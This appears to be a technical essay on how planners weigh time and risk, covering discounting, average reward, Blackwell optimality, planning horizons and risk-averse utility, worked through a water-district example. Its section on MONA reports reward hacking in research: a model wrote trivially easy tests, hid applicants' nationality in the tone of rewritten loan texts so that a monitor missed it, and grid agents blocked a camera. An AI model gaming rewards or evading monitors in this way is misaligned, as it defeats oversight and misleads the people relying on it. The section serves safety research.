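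*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion for plans whose results are all either 0 or 1. Its Pareto condition requires ranking one plan above another if it is better at infinitely many steps and worse at none. Some rankings satisfy both this condition and equal treatment while comparing every pair of plans, but none of them has an explicit description. Since a computer program is an explicit description, nobody can program such a ranking.

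Zame wrongly claimed that any ranking with equal treatment must leave almost all pairs of plans without a strict order. In a correction with the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen show that a ranking can strictly order almost every pair and still satisfy all three conditions. The error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems. Their result doesn't help engineers, because the proof that such a ranking exists also uses Szpilrajn's lemma.

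### What the theorems leave open

Some economists took results of this kind as a reason to discount. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) describe how Kenneth Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, Koopmans' argument that no satisfactory ranking of endless streams treats everyone equally. Traeger objects that nobody can claim to predict an endless stream with certainty, and that Koopmans' positive discount rate depends on the infinite horizon. The objection seems right on ethical grounds, because a sum's failure to converge gives no reason to think that people in the distant future matter less.

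A planner could also use an incomplete ranking. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys many candidates, including rules based on averages and on the worst-off. The overtaking criterion prefers one plan to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. It ranks 20 a year above 10 a year, but it doesn't rank a plan with benefits only in odd years against one with the same benefits only in even years. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that even this modest rule can't be derived from a score.

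Small changes to such a rule can bring impatience back. If a planner prefers whichever plan has the higher running total from some date onwards, however slightly higher, it will choose 100 in year 1 over 50, 25, 12.5 and so on forever. Both plans add up to 100, but the second plan's running total never reaches 100 in any year. Lauwers gives this example with a total of 1 instead of 100.

More importantly for engineers, the theorems are about rankings of every conceivable stream, and most planners need to rank far fewer. A standard model, the finite Markov decision process, has a finite number of situations (called states) and of actions in each. A planner for such a model can consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. The two usual substitutes for a discount rely on this restriction.

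### Average reward

The first substitute is the average reward per step in the long run:

average = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T as T grows without bound

where the r's are expected rewards. The endless plans that deliver 10 and 20 a year have averages of 10 and 20, so the planner picks the right one. It needs no discount factor, and swapping the results of two years has no effect on the average.

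Treating all years equally in this way means that no single year affects a plan's score. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, observe that the average return does not depend on anything gathered in finite time. Quick, Steady and Gamble all deliver nothing after year 20, so each has a long-run average of zero, the same score as a plan that never delivers any water. Similarly, a thousand-year drought at the start of an endless plan would not lower its score.

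Many policies therefore have the same average. Solms notes that these policies can still differ in what he calls bias, roughly how far ahead or behind they are before the system settles into its long-run pattern. Some algorithms improve the average first, then use bias to break ties.

Tiny probabilities can also decide how policies rank, because a slight change in a policy can make its long-run average reward jump. Suppose a pipe delivers 10 units of water a year but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of failing permanently. Its expected total is about 10 million units, but its long-run average is zero because it will eventually fail. A planner that maximises average reward would therefore prefer a pipe that drips 0.001 units a year and never fails.

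### Blackwell optimality

The second substitute keeps the discount but is meant to make its exact value irrelevant. A policy is Blackwell-optimal, a term named after David Blackwell, if no other policy does better at any γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. For the three water plans, that threshold is about 0.905, above which Gamble is always the best plan. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average reward, but a policy with the best average reward need not be Blackwell-optimal.

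Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. The proof has two steps.

The first step shows that the ranking of two policies can change only finitely many times as γ varies. The value v of a policy satisfies v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected immediate reward in each situation and P lists the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Solving for v gives a ratio of two polynomials in γ for each situation, so the difference between two policies' values in any situation is also a ratio of polynomials. That difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points.

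The second step is to find, for each pair of policies and each starting situation, the highest γ below 1 at which the two values cross. There are finitely many policies and situations, so one of these crossings is the highest, and it is still below 1. No two policies change order above that point, so whichever policy is best just above it stays best all the way up to 1.

An engineer can't find a Blackwell-optimal policy just by raising γ until the choice stops changing. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately. A second gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, so its value is 6γ − 8γ². The first action is better below γ = 0.25, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first again above 0.5. A third action, with value (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², equals the first at γ = 0.75 and is worse than it everywhere else. A planner using 0.75 might therefore pick the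 third action, which isn't Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that, even with only two policies, the better one can switch any number of times as γ approaches 1.

The Blackwell discount factor is the threshold above which every policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. In the three-action example it is 0.75. An engineer who knew this number could solve an ordinary discounted problem with a slightly higher γ and get a policy that is optimal by both undiscounted criteria.

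### How close to 1 is close enough?

The threshold can be very high. Let one plan pay 1 unit a step forever, while another pays nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1.01 forever. Their discounted values are

first plan: 1/(1 − γ)

second plan: 1.01 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − γ)

The second plan has the higher discounted value when γ¹⁰⁰⁰ exceeds 1/1.01, which requires a γ above roughly 0.99999. At γ = 0.999, which many engineers would consider patient, the second plan is worth only 37% as much as the first. The average-reward planner chooses the second plan because 1.01 is more than 1, and the Blackwell-optimal planner chooses it too. If each step is a year, the second plan's running total takes 101,000 years to catch up with the first's.

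Grand-Clément and Petrik give a general bound on the threshold for any finite model whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m. The Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

η = 1/(2 × N^(N/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^N)

N = 2S − 1

L = 2 × S × R × m^(2S) × 4^S

Here S is the number of situations and R is the largest numerator, in absolute value, among the rewards. The proof treats each crossing of two policies as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last crossing must be at least some minimum distance below 1.

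The bound requires no further assumptions about the structure of the problem, and the authors describe it as the first general way to turn average-reward problems into discounted ones. It is also extremely conservative. With two situations, m = 10 and R = 10, η is about 4 × 10⁻²³, so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − η to 1. The authors expect that tighter bounds are possible, especially for particular kinds of problem.

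Later work found cases where no threshold exists. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) studies planners that know only a range for each probability and prepare for the worst case within it. With some ranges, the values of two policies keep crossing as γ approaches 1, so Blackwell's second step fails and there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. If the worst case for each action is independent of the others, there is always a policy that comes as close as desired to the best value at every γ near enough to 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy also exists if the functions describing the ranges are simple enough, as they are in virtually all models of this type in use. If the worst cases for different actions in the same situation are linked, even an average-optimal policy may not exist.

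### What the substitutes favour

The two criteria agree about the 1,000-step wait, but they disagree about many other choices.

| Choice | Average reward | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a step forever, or nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1.01 forever | The second | The second |
| The same, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanent closure at each step | Tie | The first |
| Quick, Steady or Gamble | Three-way tie | Gamble |
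| 10 in every odd year, or 10 in every even year | Tie | Odd years |
| 100 in year 1, or 100 in year 20 | Tie | Year 1 |

Maximising average reward favours people alive after the system has settled into its long-run pattern. If no plan's rewards last forever, it ranks all plans equally. In the second row, both schemes eventually close, so both averages are zero, even though the first plan has an expected total of 10,000 and the second only about 9,140.

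Blackwell optimality also ranks plans first by long-run average, but it separates plans with equal averages by their earlier results. When every plan comes to an end, it compares undiscounted totals, which makes it the better substitute for a district whose water scheme will close one day. It is not quite impartial about dates, because if the totals are equal too, it ranks the earlier delivery higher, as 100 in year 1 beats 100 in year 20 at every γ below 1. Zame lists a ranking of this kind among those that treat all generations equally, but the ranking fails his own test, since swapping the results of years 1 and 20 changes a plan's rank.

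For a district that expects its water supply to last forever, any permanent improvement outweighs any finite wait under both criteria. The second plan would still rank higher if the wait were a million years and the gain a thousandth of a percent. Residents who went without water during that wait would have little reason to consider either criterion neutral.

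## How far ahead the planner looks

Average reward and Blackwell optimality both evaluate plans over an endless future. Most real planners look ahead only to a cutoff, and nothing after it affects the plan. With γ = 1 and risk neutrality, changing the cutoff alone can make any of the three water plans rank first.

| Planning horizon | Quick | Steady | Gamble | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
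| 9 years | 100 | 90 | 0 | Quick |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 0 | Quick and Steady tie |
| 11 years | 100 | 110 | 0 | Steady |
| 12 years | 100 | 120 | 300 | Gamble |
| 20 years | 100 | 200 | 300 | Gamble |

With an 11-year horizon, a risk-neutral planner chooses Steady, which it would not do at any discount factor over the full 20 years. Discounting gradually reduces the value placed on Gamble's water from year to year, whereas an 11-year cutoff counts year 11 in full and ignores everything from year 12 on.

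### Fixed dates and rolling horizons

A planner with a fixed end date, such as the end of year 20, looks fewer years ahead as the date approaches. Lattimore and Hutter point out that somebody has to know this date in advance. A rolling horizon moves forward with the planner, so a planner that looks nine years ahead in year 1 still looks nine years ahead in year 4. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* adds the indefinite horizon, which suits an agent that has to reach some location. The agent plans as far as its arrival, however many steps that takes, and ignores what it will do afterwards.

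Suppose the district's planner looks nine years ahead and picks Quick. If the horizon moves forward each year, it includes year 12 by year 4, and the planner would then rank Gamble higher, but the district would already have used Quick's water. If the horizon stays fixed at year 9, the planner would never rank Gamble above Quick, although the district would be just as short of water.

The evaluation horizon is the period over which the principal judges the results, which is 20 years for the district. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat this horizon as part of the problem and the planning horizon as a parameter of the algorithm. A planner that looks nine years ahead can therefore work for a principal who judges results over 20 years. By the principal's standard, Quick is 200,000 litres worse than Gamble on average.

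*Which model features matter?* (2020) compares planning horizons in models of electricity supply from 2015 to 2050. All the models minimise cost, some over the whole span and others, called myopic, separately for each period within it. From 2040 onwards, one whole-span model built gas plants with carbon capture and used more onshore wind and less conventional gas than its myopic counterpart. The horizon mattered most when the carbon price rose slowly. In that case the myopic model met 10–20% of energy demand with coal from 2035 onwards.

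### Endless postponement

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a rolling horizon leads to the worst possible result. An agent can collect a reward once. The reward is 1/2 in step 1, 2/3 in step 2, 3/4 in step 3 and so on, rising towards 1. The agent counts the current step and the next one equally and ignores everything later, so it always waits for the larger reward in the next step and never collects anything.

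1. In step 1, the agent can collect 1/2 now or wait and collect 2/3 in step 2. It waits.
2. In step 2, it can collect 2/3 now or wait and collect 3/4 in step 3. It waits again.
3. The same comparison comes up in every later step, so the agent never collects anything.

Looking further ahead doesn't help. An agent with a 100-step rolling horizon always plans to collect in the last step of its horizon, which moves forward with each step, so it never collects. An agent that considers only the current step does better, because it takes 1/2 immediately. With a fixed end date at step 10, the agent waits until then and collects 10/11. Exponential discounting also leads the agent to collect. At γ = 0.9, it does so in step 3, because the discounted reward is 0.5 in step 1, 0.6 in step 2, 0.608 in step 3 and 0.583 in step 4.

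An agent that knows its horizon will move can avoid the trap by predicting its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game in which a different player makes the decision at each step. If the player in step 2 expects the player in step 3 to wait, then waiting in step 2 would bring nothing within the two steps that count. The player in step 2 therefore collects 2/3, and the player in step 1 can safely wait. But the game has a second solution, in which the player in step 1 collects 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use time-consistent discounts.

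The example is extreme. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, and Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few strategic games have rewards like those in the example. They also show that cutting off a time-consistent discount does little harm if the cutoff is far enough away. A district that can always get slightly better pumps by waiting another year resembles the example more than a chess program does.

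### End effects and terminal values

A cutoff also distorts what a planner does just before it. Suppose the district has an aquifer that can supply 6 a year indefinitely, or 60 all at once if the district pumps it dry. A planner with a fixed end date of year 20 will pump it dry in year 20, because water left underground adds nothing to the score. It will also stop maintaining the pipes once repairs no longer pay for themselves by year 20. These distortions are called end effects.

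A rolling horizon happens to save the aquifer, because the best plan is always to pump it dry in the last year of the horizon, and that year never arrives. But if trees planted above the reservoir take 25 years to improve the supply, a planner that always looks 20 years ahead will never plant them.

Engineers can reduce end effects by adding a terminal value, a score for whatever is left at the cutoff. To set it, they have to decide what an intact aquifer is worth in year 20. If they count n more years without a discount, it is worth 6n, so the planner drains it when n is below 10 and keeps it when n is above 10. If they count an endless future at γ = 0.9, the aquifer is worth 54 and the planner drains it. At γ = 0.95, it is worth 114 and the planner keeps it. So even with a cutoff at year 20, the engineers have to decide how much to value the years after it.

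### When the cutoff makes no difference

In some problems, the exact cutoff doesn't matter once it is late enough. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines the effective planning horizon as the length beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. For the three water plans, that horizon is 12 years, because the planner picks Gamble at 12 years and at every longer horizon. This is only true because none of the plans has any results after year 20.

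*How long is long enough?* (2024), also about energy storage, uses a stricter test. A planning horizon is a forecast horizon if the planner's first decisions remain optimal whatever prices are after the cutoff. Such a horizon can exist for a battery because the battery can fill up or run empty. If the best schedule leaves it full on Tuesday night whatever Wednesday's prices are, those prices can't affect what it should do on Monday.

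Once an engineer has found a forecast horizon, extending it doesn't change the planner's first decisions, so the choice of horizon is technical. The district has no such horizon if this year's choice can affect deliveries of any size decades from now, because a large enough later delivery could always reverse the ranking of this year's options.

### Why real planners stop somewhere

Looking further ahead takes more computation. A planner that chooses between two actions each year has about a million possible sequences of actions over 20 years and about a trillion over 40. Some algorithms avoid listing the sequences by calculating the value of each situation once, but this works only if there are few enough situations. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner on RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps, and found that searching that many steps ahead was infeasible.

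Recent planners that learn a model of their surroundings look only a short way ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one that plans six steps ahead, then observes the result of each step and plans again. On all four tasks tested, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation, and the results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at six. Prediction errors build up with each step, so a planner that looks further ahead relies on less accurate predictions.

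### The case for a technical setting

Those errors are the best reason to treat the planning horizon as a technical setting. Even a principal who cares about the distant future may get better results from a planner that ignores it. Jiang and colleagues explained why in 2015. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and collected data by acting at random for 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps. From each set of data they estimated a model and calculated its best policy at various discount factors. They then scored these policies in the true problem at γ = 0.99. (Their measure of the planning horizon is the effective horizon of the discount factor.)

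The planning factor that scored best was, on average, between 0.4 and 0.65, so the planner did best by looking two or three steps ahead, even though it was evaluated over 100 steps. With more data, the best planning horizon became longer.

The explanation is overfitting, which means treating chance patterns in a small set of data as real. A planner that looks further ahead has more policies to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that exploits an error in the model. Jiang and colleagues counted the policies that could be optimal for a given reward function if the effects of actions were unknown. At γ = 0, only the policy of taking the highest immediate reward qualifies, barring ties. The number never falls as γ rises, and for problems of this size it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

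They also proved a limit on how much a planner can lose by using γ instead of the evaluation factor γₑ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n))

R is the largest possible reward, S the number of situations, A the number of actions, P the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n the number of observations of each action in each situation. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from the model's inaccuracy. It grows with γ and shrinks as n increases, so the γ that best balances the two losses is usually below γₑ and moves towards it as data accumulate.

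Planners with an accurate model can have the same problem if they only have time to sample a few possible futures. Jiang and colleagues gave their planner 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs on RockSample. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended this work to planners that can't see everything relevant. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten situations each, then made some situations look identical, leaving eight, six, four, two or one that the planner could tell apart. For each version they estimated the Blackwell discount factor, above which more patience no longer changes the best policy. It tended to fall as the planner saw less. When all situations looked the same, a planner with γ = 0 lost nothing. A planner that sees less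 has less control over where it ends up, so it gains less from looking ahead.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest factor, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate noise, a lower factor could do better, and with heavy noise, no agent learned the task. This evidence is weaker than that from the random problems because a lower factor helped at only one noise level in one simple task.

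*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on how well a model predicts the next step when choosing the horizon. Among three versions of a model tested on one task, the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst long-range planner. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so the study doesn't establish whether accuracy itself caused the poor planning.

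These findings can justify a short planning horizon, but they can't determine the evaluation horizon. Jiang and colleagues set the evaluation factor to 0.99 in advance and measured every loss with it. They also tested a practical way to choose the planning factor, which is to plan with one part of the data and score the policies on another. The scoring also uses the evaluation factor, so somebody must decide how much the later future counts before an engineer can use this method.

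Their random problems also favored short-sighted planners. Rewards of similar size are spread over all ten situations, and each action can lead to five of them, so a choice that is good for the next few steps is seldom disastrous later. The district, by contrast, has to choose between water now and more water later. If its forecasts become unreliable after year 10, a ten-year horizon gives Gamble's water no value, as if it were certain never to arrive. An engineer who doubts Gamble's prospects could instead halve its chance of success in the model. Gamble would then score 150 over 20 years and Steady 200, so the planner would choose Steady and the district would get water every year.

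### A short horizon for safety

Engineers can also shorten a horizon to make an AI system safer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They worry most about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the checks on a later one. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to maximise

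immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a trained model or a research team, but must not base the estimate on what the action led to. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the later rewards in place of this estimate. Under MONA, an agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that would raise later rewards unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

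Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it received a high reward even though its code did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, it received less reward but wrote better code. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

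In the second environment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. After training with MONA, the model scored about as well as it could have without using nationality.

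The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes for a double reward, but the MONA agent didn't.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast from the published data, with hacking rates of 91.5% under ordinary training and zero under MONA. These MONA agents received ideal approval, calculated from the desired behaviour. In small trials with approval from a learned model, the best version still didn't hack, but it was of little use. It did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

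MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer would probably not have approved it, because it looked like a blunder even to top players. Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers. When they based approval on simulated outcomes in the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned.

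A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward, even with a perfect model. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. They therefore can't prove that shortening the horizon rules out any particular class of hacks.

Another version of MONA counts rewards for several steps and then adds approval for the situation the planner reaches. This approval acts as a terminal value, so the overseer judges what happens after those steps. If the district used one-step MONA, Quick would earn 100 in the first year, Steady 10 and Gamble nothing. The planner would choose Gamble only if the overseer's approval of it exceeded approval of Quick by more than 100 and approval of Steady by more than 10, so the overseer would have to decide what water in year 12 is worth.

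## How the planner treats risk

With a 20-year horizon and no discount, Gamble's water counts in full, but the planner still has to decide what a one-half chance of it is worth. A risk-neutral planner multiplies 600 by one half and gets 300, which is more than Steady's 200. This result depends on the unit the planner uses.

### Neutral in which unit?

Suppose the planner averages the square root of litres instead of litres. Gamble scores half of √600, or 12.2, and Steady scores √200, or 14.1, so the planner picks Steady. Squaring each score gives the plan's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that would get the same score, which is 150 litres for Gamble and 200 litres for Steady. This planner is also risk-neutral, but in the square root of litres.

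More natural units can have the same effect. Suppose the district needs 150 for drinking and washing over the 20 years and would use any extra water on gardens. A planner that is risk-neutral in drinking and washing water values Steady at 150, Quick at 100 and Gamble at 75, so Gamble drops from first place to last. A planner that is risk-neutral in the square of litres values Gamble at 424, well above its average. Switching from litres to gallons doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every amount by the same number. The ranking can change only if the value of an extra litre in the new unit depends on how many litres there are already.

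Planning software can hide this choice of unit. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until a machine can carry them out, is common in robotics and games. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) classes three kinds of HTN planner as risk-neutral: those that maximise the probability of success, those that maximise the chance of staying within a cost limit, and those that minimise total cost, given one fixed cost for each action. The label fits the planners that minimise total cost, but a planner that maximises its chance of meeting a limit is risk-neutral only about the number of limits it meets. In the district, a planner that maximises the chance of delivering at least 150 picks Steady. If the target is 250, it picks Gamble, the only plan that can reach it.

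### What expected utility theory leaves open

Many people would say that a rational planner should maximise expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument in the 1940s, using the four standard axioms that Bowling and colleagues later built on. One axiom requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third gamble. If someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u.

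The function can be built from the person's own answers.

1. Give the worst result (no water) a utility of 0 and the best result (600) a utility of 1.
2. For each amount in between, ask what chance of getting 600 would be exactly as good as having that amount for sure. This chance is the amount's utility.
3. In every plan, replace each amount with the equivalent chance of 600. Each plan then amounts to a single chance of 600, and the best plan is the one with the highest chance.

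The district's choice between Steady and Gamble depends on what chance of 600 the principal considers as good as a sure 200. Gamble offers a chance of one half. A principal who answers one third is risk-neutral in litres and prefers Gamble. A principal who answers 0.58 is risk-neutral in the square root of litres and prefers Steady. Both principals satisfy all four axioms. Under the theorem, an engineer should therefore maximise the average of some curve, but the principal has to provide the curve.

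The theorem also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Alnazer and colleagues follow the economist Frank Knight in separating risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them from data, from uncertainty, where data can reveal only so much. For uncertain cases they use a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both a person's probabilities and a utility function from preferences but still leaves the shape of that function up to the person.

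### Four ways to be averse to risk

The square root is an example of concave utility, in which each extra litre adds less than the one before. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

CE = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

where E is the average over possible futures and u⁻¹ converts utility back into litres. If u(x) = xᵇ, with b between 0 and 1, Gamble's certainty equivalent is 600 × (½)^(1/b). At b = 0.5 this is 150. The planner prefers Steady when b is below about 0.63.

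With this kind of curve, the planner's choice depends on what the district already has. If another source is certain to deliver 1,000, the square-root planner values Gamble as much as a sure additional 282. That is more than Steady's 200, so it picks Gamble. The planner accepts more risk in this case because the district can no longer end up with nothing.

Exponential utility removes this dependence:

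u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

CE = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

A larger α means more aversion to risk. At α = 0.005 per thousand litres, Gamble is worth 129 thousand litres, whether or not there is another source. The planner prefers Steady when α is above about 0.0024. Exponential utility also limits how much an uncertain prize can be worth. An even chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, is never worth more than ln(2)/α, however large the prize. At α = 0.005, that limit is 139 thousand litres. Like the discount factor, α has no meaning without a unit. If an engineer switches the model from thousands of litres to litres and leaves α at 0.005, the planner will value Gamble at 139 litres instead of 129 thousand.

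Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is popular in finance, is the average over the worst share q of possible futures. If q is one half or less, those futures contain no water and Gamble is worth nothing. If q is larger, Gamble is worth

600 × (q − ½)/q

At q = 0.6 this is 100, and the planner prefers Steady whenever q is below 0.75.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility. She argued that people can value every litre equally and still care especially about how badly things might go. Her rule starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For a gamble with two results, the score is

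u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better result. If u is simply litres and r(p) = p², Gamble scores 0 + ¼ × 600 = 150. The planner prefers Steady when r(½) is less than one third. Unlike the square-root planner, this one still prefers Steady when the district has another 1,000 for sure.

| Rule | Setting | Certainty equivalent of Gamble | Steady wins when |
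|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral in litres | None | 300 | Never |
| Power utility, xᵇ | b = 0.5 | 150 | b is below 0.63 |
| Exponential utility | α = 0.005 | 129 | α is above 0.0024 |
| CVaR | Worst 60% | 100 | The share is below 75% |
| Buchak's rule, with utility in litres | r(p) = p² | 150 | r(½) is below ⅓ |

Each of the four alternatives has a numerical setting that determines the district's plan. Risk neutrality in litres is appealing partly because it needs no such setting.

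### Many small bets

The most common argument for risk neutrality is that good and bad luck even out. Suppose a ministry plans for 100 districts like this one and cares only about the total amount of water. Choosing Steady everywhere gives 20,000, while choosing Gamble everywhere gives 30,000 on average. If the gambles are independent, the chance of getting less than 20,000 from them is about 1 in 2,300. Even a ministry with a square-root curve would value the 100 gambles at about 29,900 and choose them. Averaging litres is therefore a good shortcut for a planner that makes many small, independent decisions, even if its principal dislikes risk.

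The shortcut fails when the bets succeed or fail together. If all 100 schemes draw on the same aquifer, the total is either 60,000 or nothing, and the square-root ministry values that gamble at 15,000. Copies of a single planner can create the same problem, because an error in their shared model could make them overestimate Gamble's chances in every district. The argument also assumes that only the total matters. Even with independent gambles, around 50 districts would get no water, so the ministry may be satisfied when many residents are not. A district that makes this choice only once has no other gambles to offset a loss.

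Some risk-averse planners refuse the bets even when they are repeated. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of several independent gambles is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents, because the average of e^(−α(X + Y)) is the product of the averages of e^(−αX) and e^(−αY). At α = 0.005, the 100 gambles are worth about 12,900 to the ministry, so it chooses Steady everywhere, even though Steady has only a tiny chance of doing better than the gambles. The economist Paul Samuelson argued more generally in 1963 that someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth should also refuse a series of such bets.

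Most people would probably find the ministry's caution excessive. This is a reason to doubt that exponential utility with α = 0.005 describes what the ministry wants, but the ministry isn't contradicting itself.

### Consistency over a sequence of choices

Another argument is that planners with unusual attitudes to risk can abandon their own plans. Suppose a survey has an even chance of finding a spring that will supply 1,000. If it finds nothing, the district will choose between Steady and Gamble. The table shows how two planners with settings from the previous table score this choice before and after the survey.

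| Planner | Steady, before | Gamble, before | Steady, after finding no spring | Gamble, after finding no spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 60% | 333 | 417 | 200 | 100 |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 400 | 437.5 | 200 | 150 |

Before the survey, both planners intend to choose Gamble if there is no spring. When the survey finds none, they switch to Steady, although they have learned nothing new about either plan. The CVaR planner switches because the survey changes which futures make up its worst 60%. Initially, these include some in which the survey finds a spring. Gamble yields zero in only half of the futures without a spring, and its successes raise the average of the rest. After the survey rules out a spring, Gamble yields no water in half of the remaining futures, and these failures make up most of the worst 60%.

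A planner that maximises expected utility can't reverse its choice in this way, because the spring adds the same amount to the scores of both plans and so cancels out of the comparison. Under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which one is preferred. CVaR and Buchak's rule both violate this axiom.

The argument is a good reason to maximise expected utility, but not to be risk-neutral in particular, because the square-root and exponential planners also stick to their plans. Among planners that maximise expected utility and prefer more to less, however, only a risk-neutral one always ranks gambles the same way both when the same sum is added to every amount and when every amount is multiplied by the same positive number. This is convenient for an engineer who doesn't know what else the district has or how large future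 decisions will be. But a principal may well want a planner to be more careful with the entire water supply than with a bucket of water.

### How risk and delay interact

A planner with a rule such as CVaR can avoid reversing its earlier plans by judging every decision by its original standard. Moghimi and colleagues build planners that do this by tracking the date and a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock. The planner needs this information to calculate how a decision now affects the score it was maximising at the start.

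In the spring example, such a planner would still choose Gamble after the survey. It keeps its plan, but residents could fairly ask why a spring that was never found should make them accept a gamble. Moghimi and colleagues note that a planner that maximises CVaR alone can also become indifferent to what happens next once it has accumulated enough reward, roughly because nothing that follows can affect its worst cases.

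In tests on 50 Atari video games with hyperbolic discounting, agents using the consistent approach did better in 39 games than agents that restarted the discount at every step, with a median improvement of 18%. The comparison used three training runs per game. It averaged rewards without any risk aversion, so it supports time consistency but not a particular attitude to risk.

A second experiment varied risk attitudes as well. Simulated investors could buy one goal for 100 halfway through and another for 150 at the end. When the later goal was twice as valuable, risk-neutral investors with hyperbolic discounting were much more likely to buy the earlier one than those with exponential discounting. Risk-averse investors chose safer portfolios and usually bought only one goal. They tended to buy the earlier goal as soon as they could afford it, so the type of discounting made less difference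 to them.

Discounting can also reduce a planner's aversion to later risks. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.005, the planner required a larger sure amount to give up an even chance of 600 in year 12 than in year 1. For year 50 it would require 299, almost the average of 300. This happens because the discount shrinks later amounts, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. If district planners want to be especially careful about a disaster in year 50, a discount weakens that caution as well as reducing the disaster's weight.

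Moghimi and colleagues prove a general version of this for bounded rewards, smooth increasing utility curves and discounts that fade to zero. For exponential utility, they also limit how much a planner can lose by becoming risk-neutral after some date T:

loss ≤ αΔ²D²/8

Here Δ is the range of possible rewards at each step and D is the sum of the discount weights from T onwards. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.005 and yearly rewards between 0 and 600, a planner that becomes risk-neutral after 50 steps loses at most about 0.6, measured in thousands of litres at the starting date. Without a discount, D is infinite in an endless problem, so the guarantee no longer holds.

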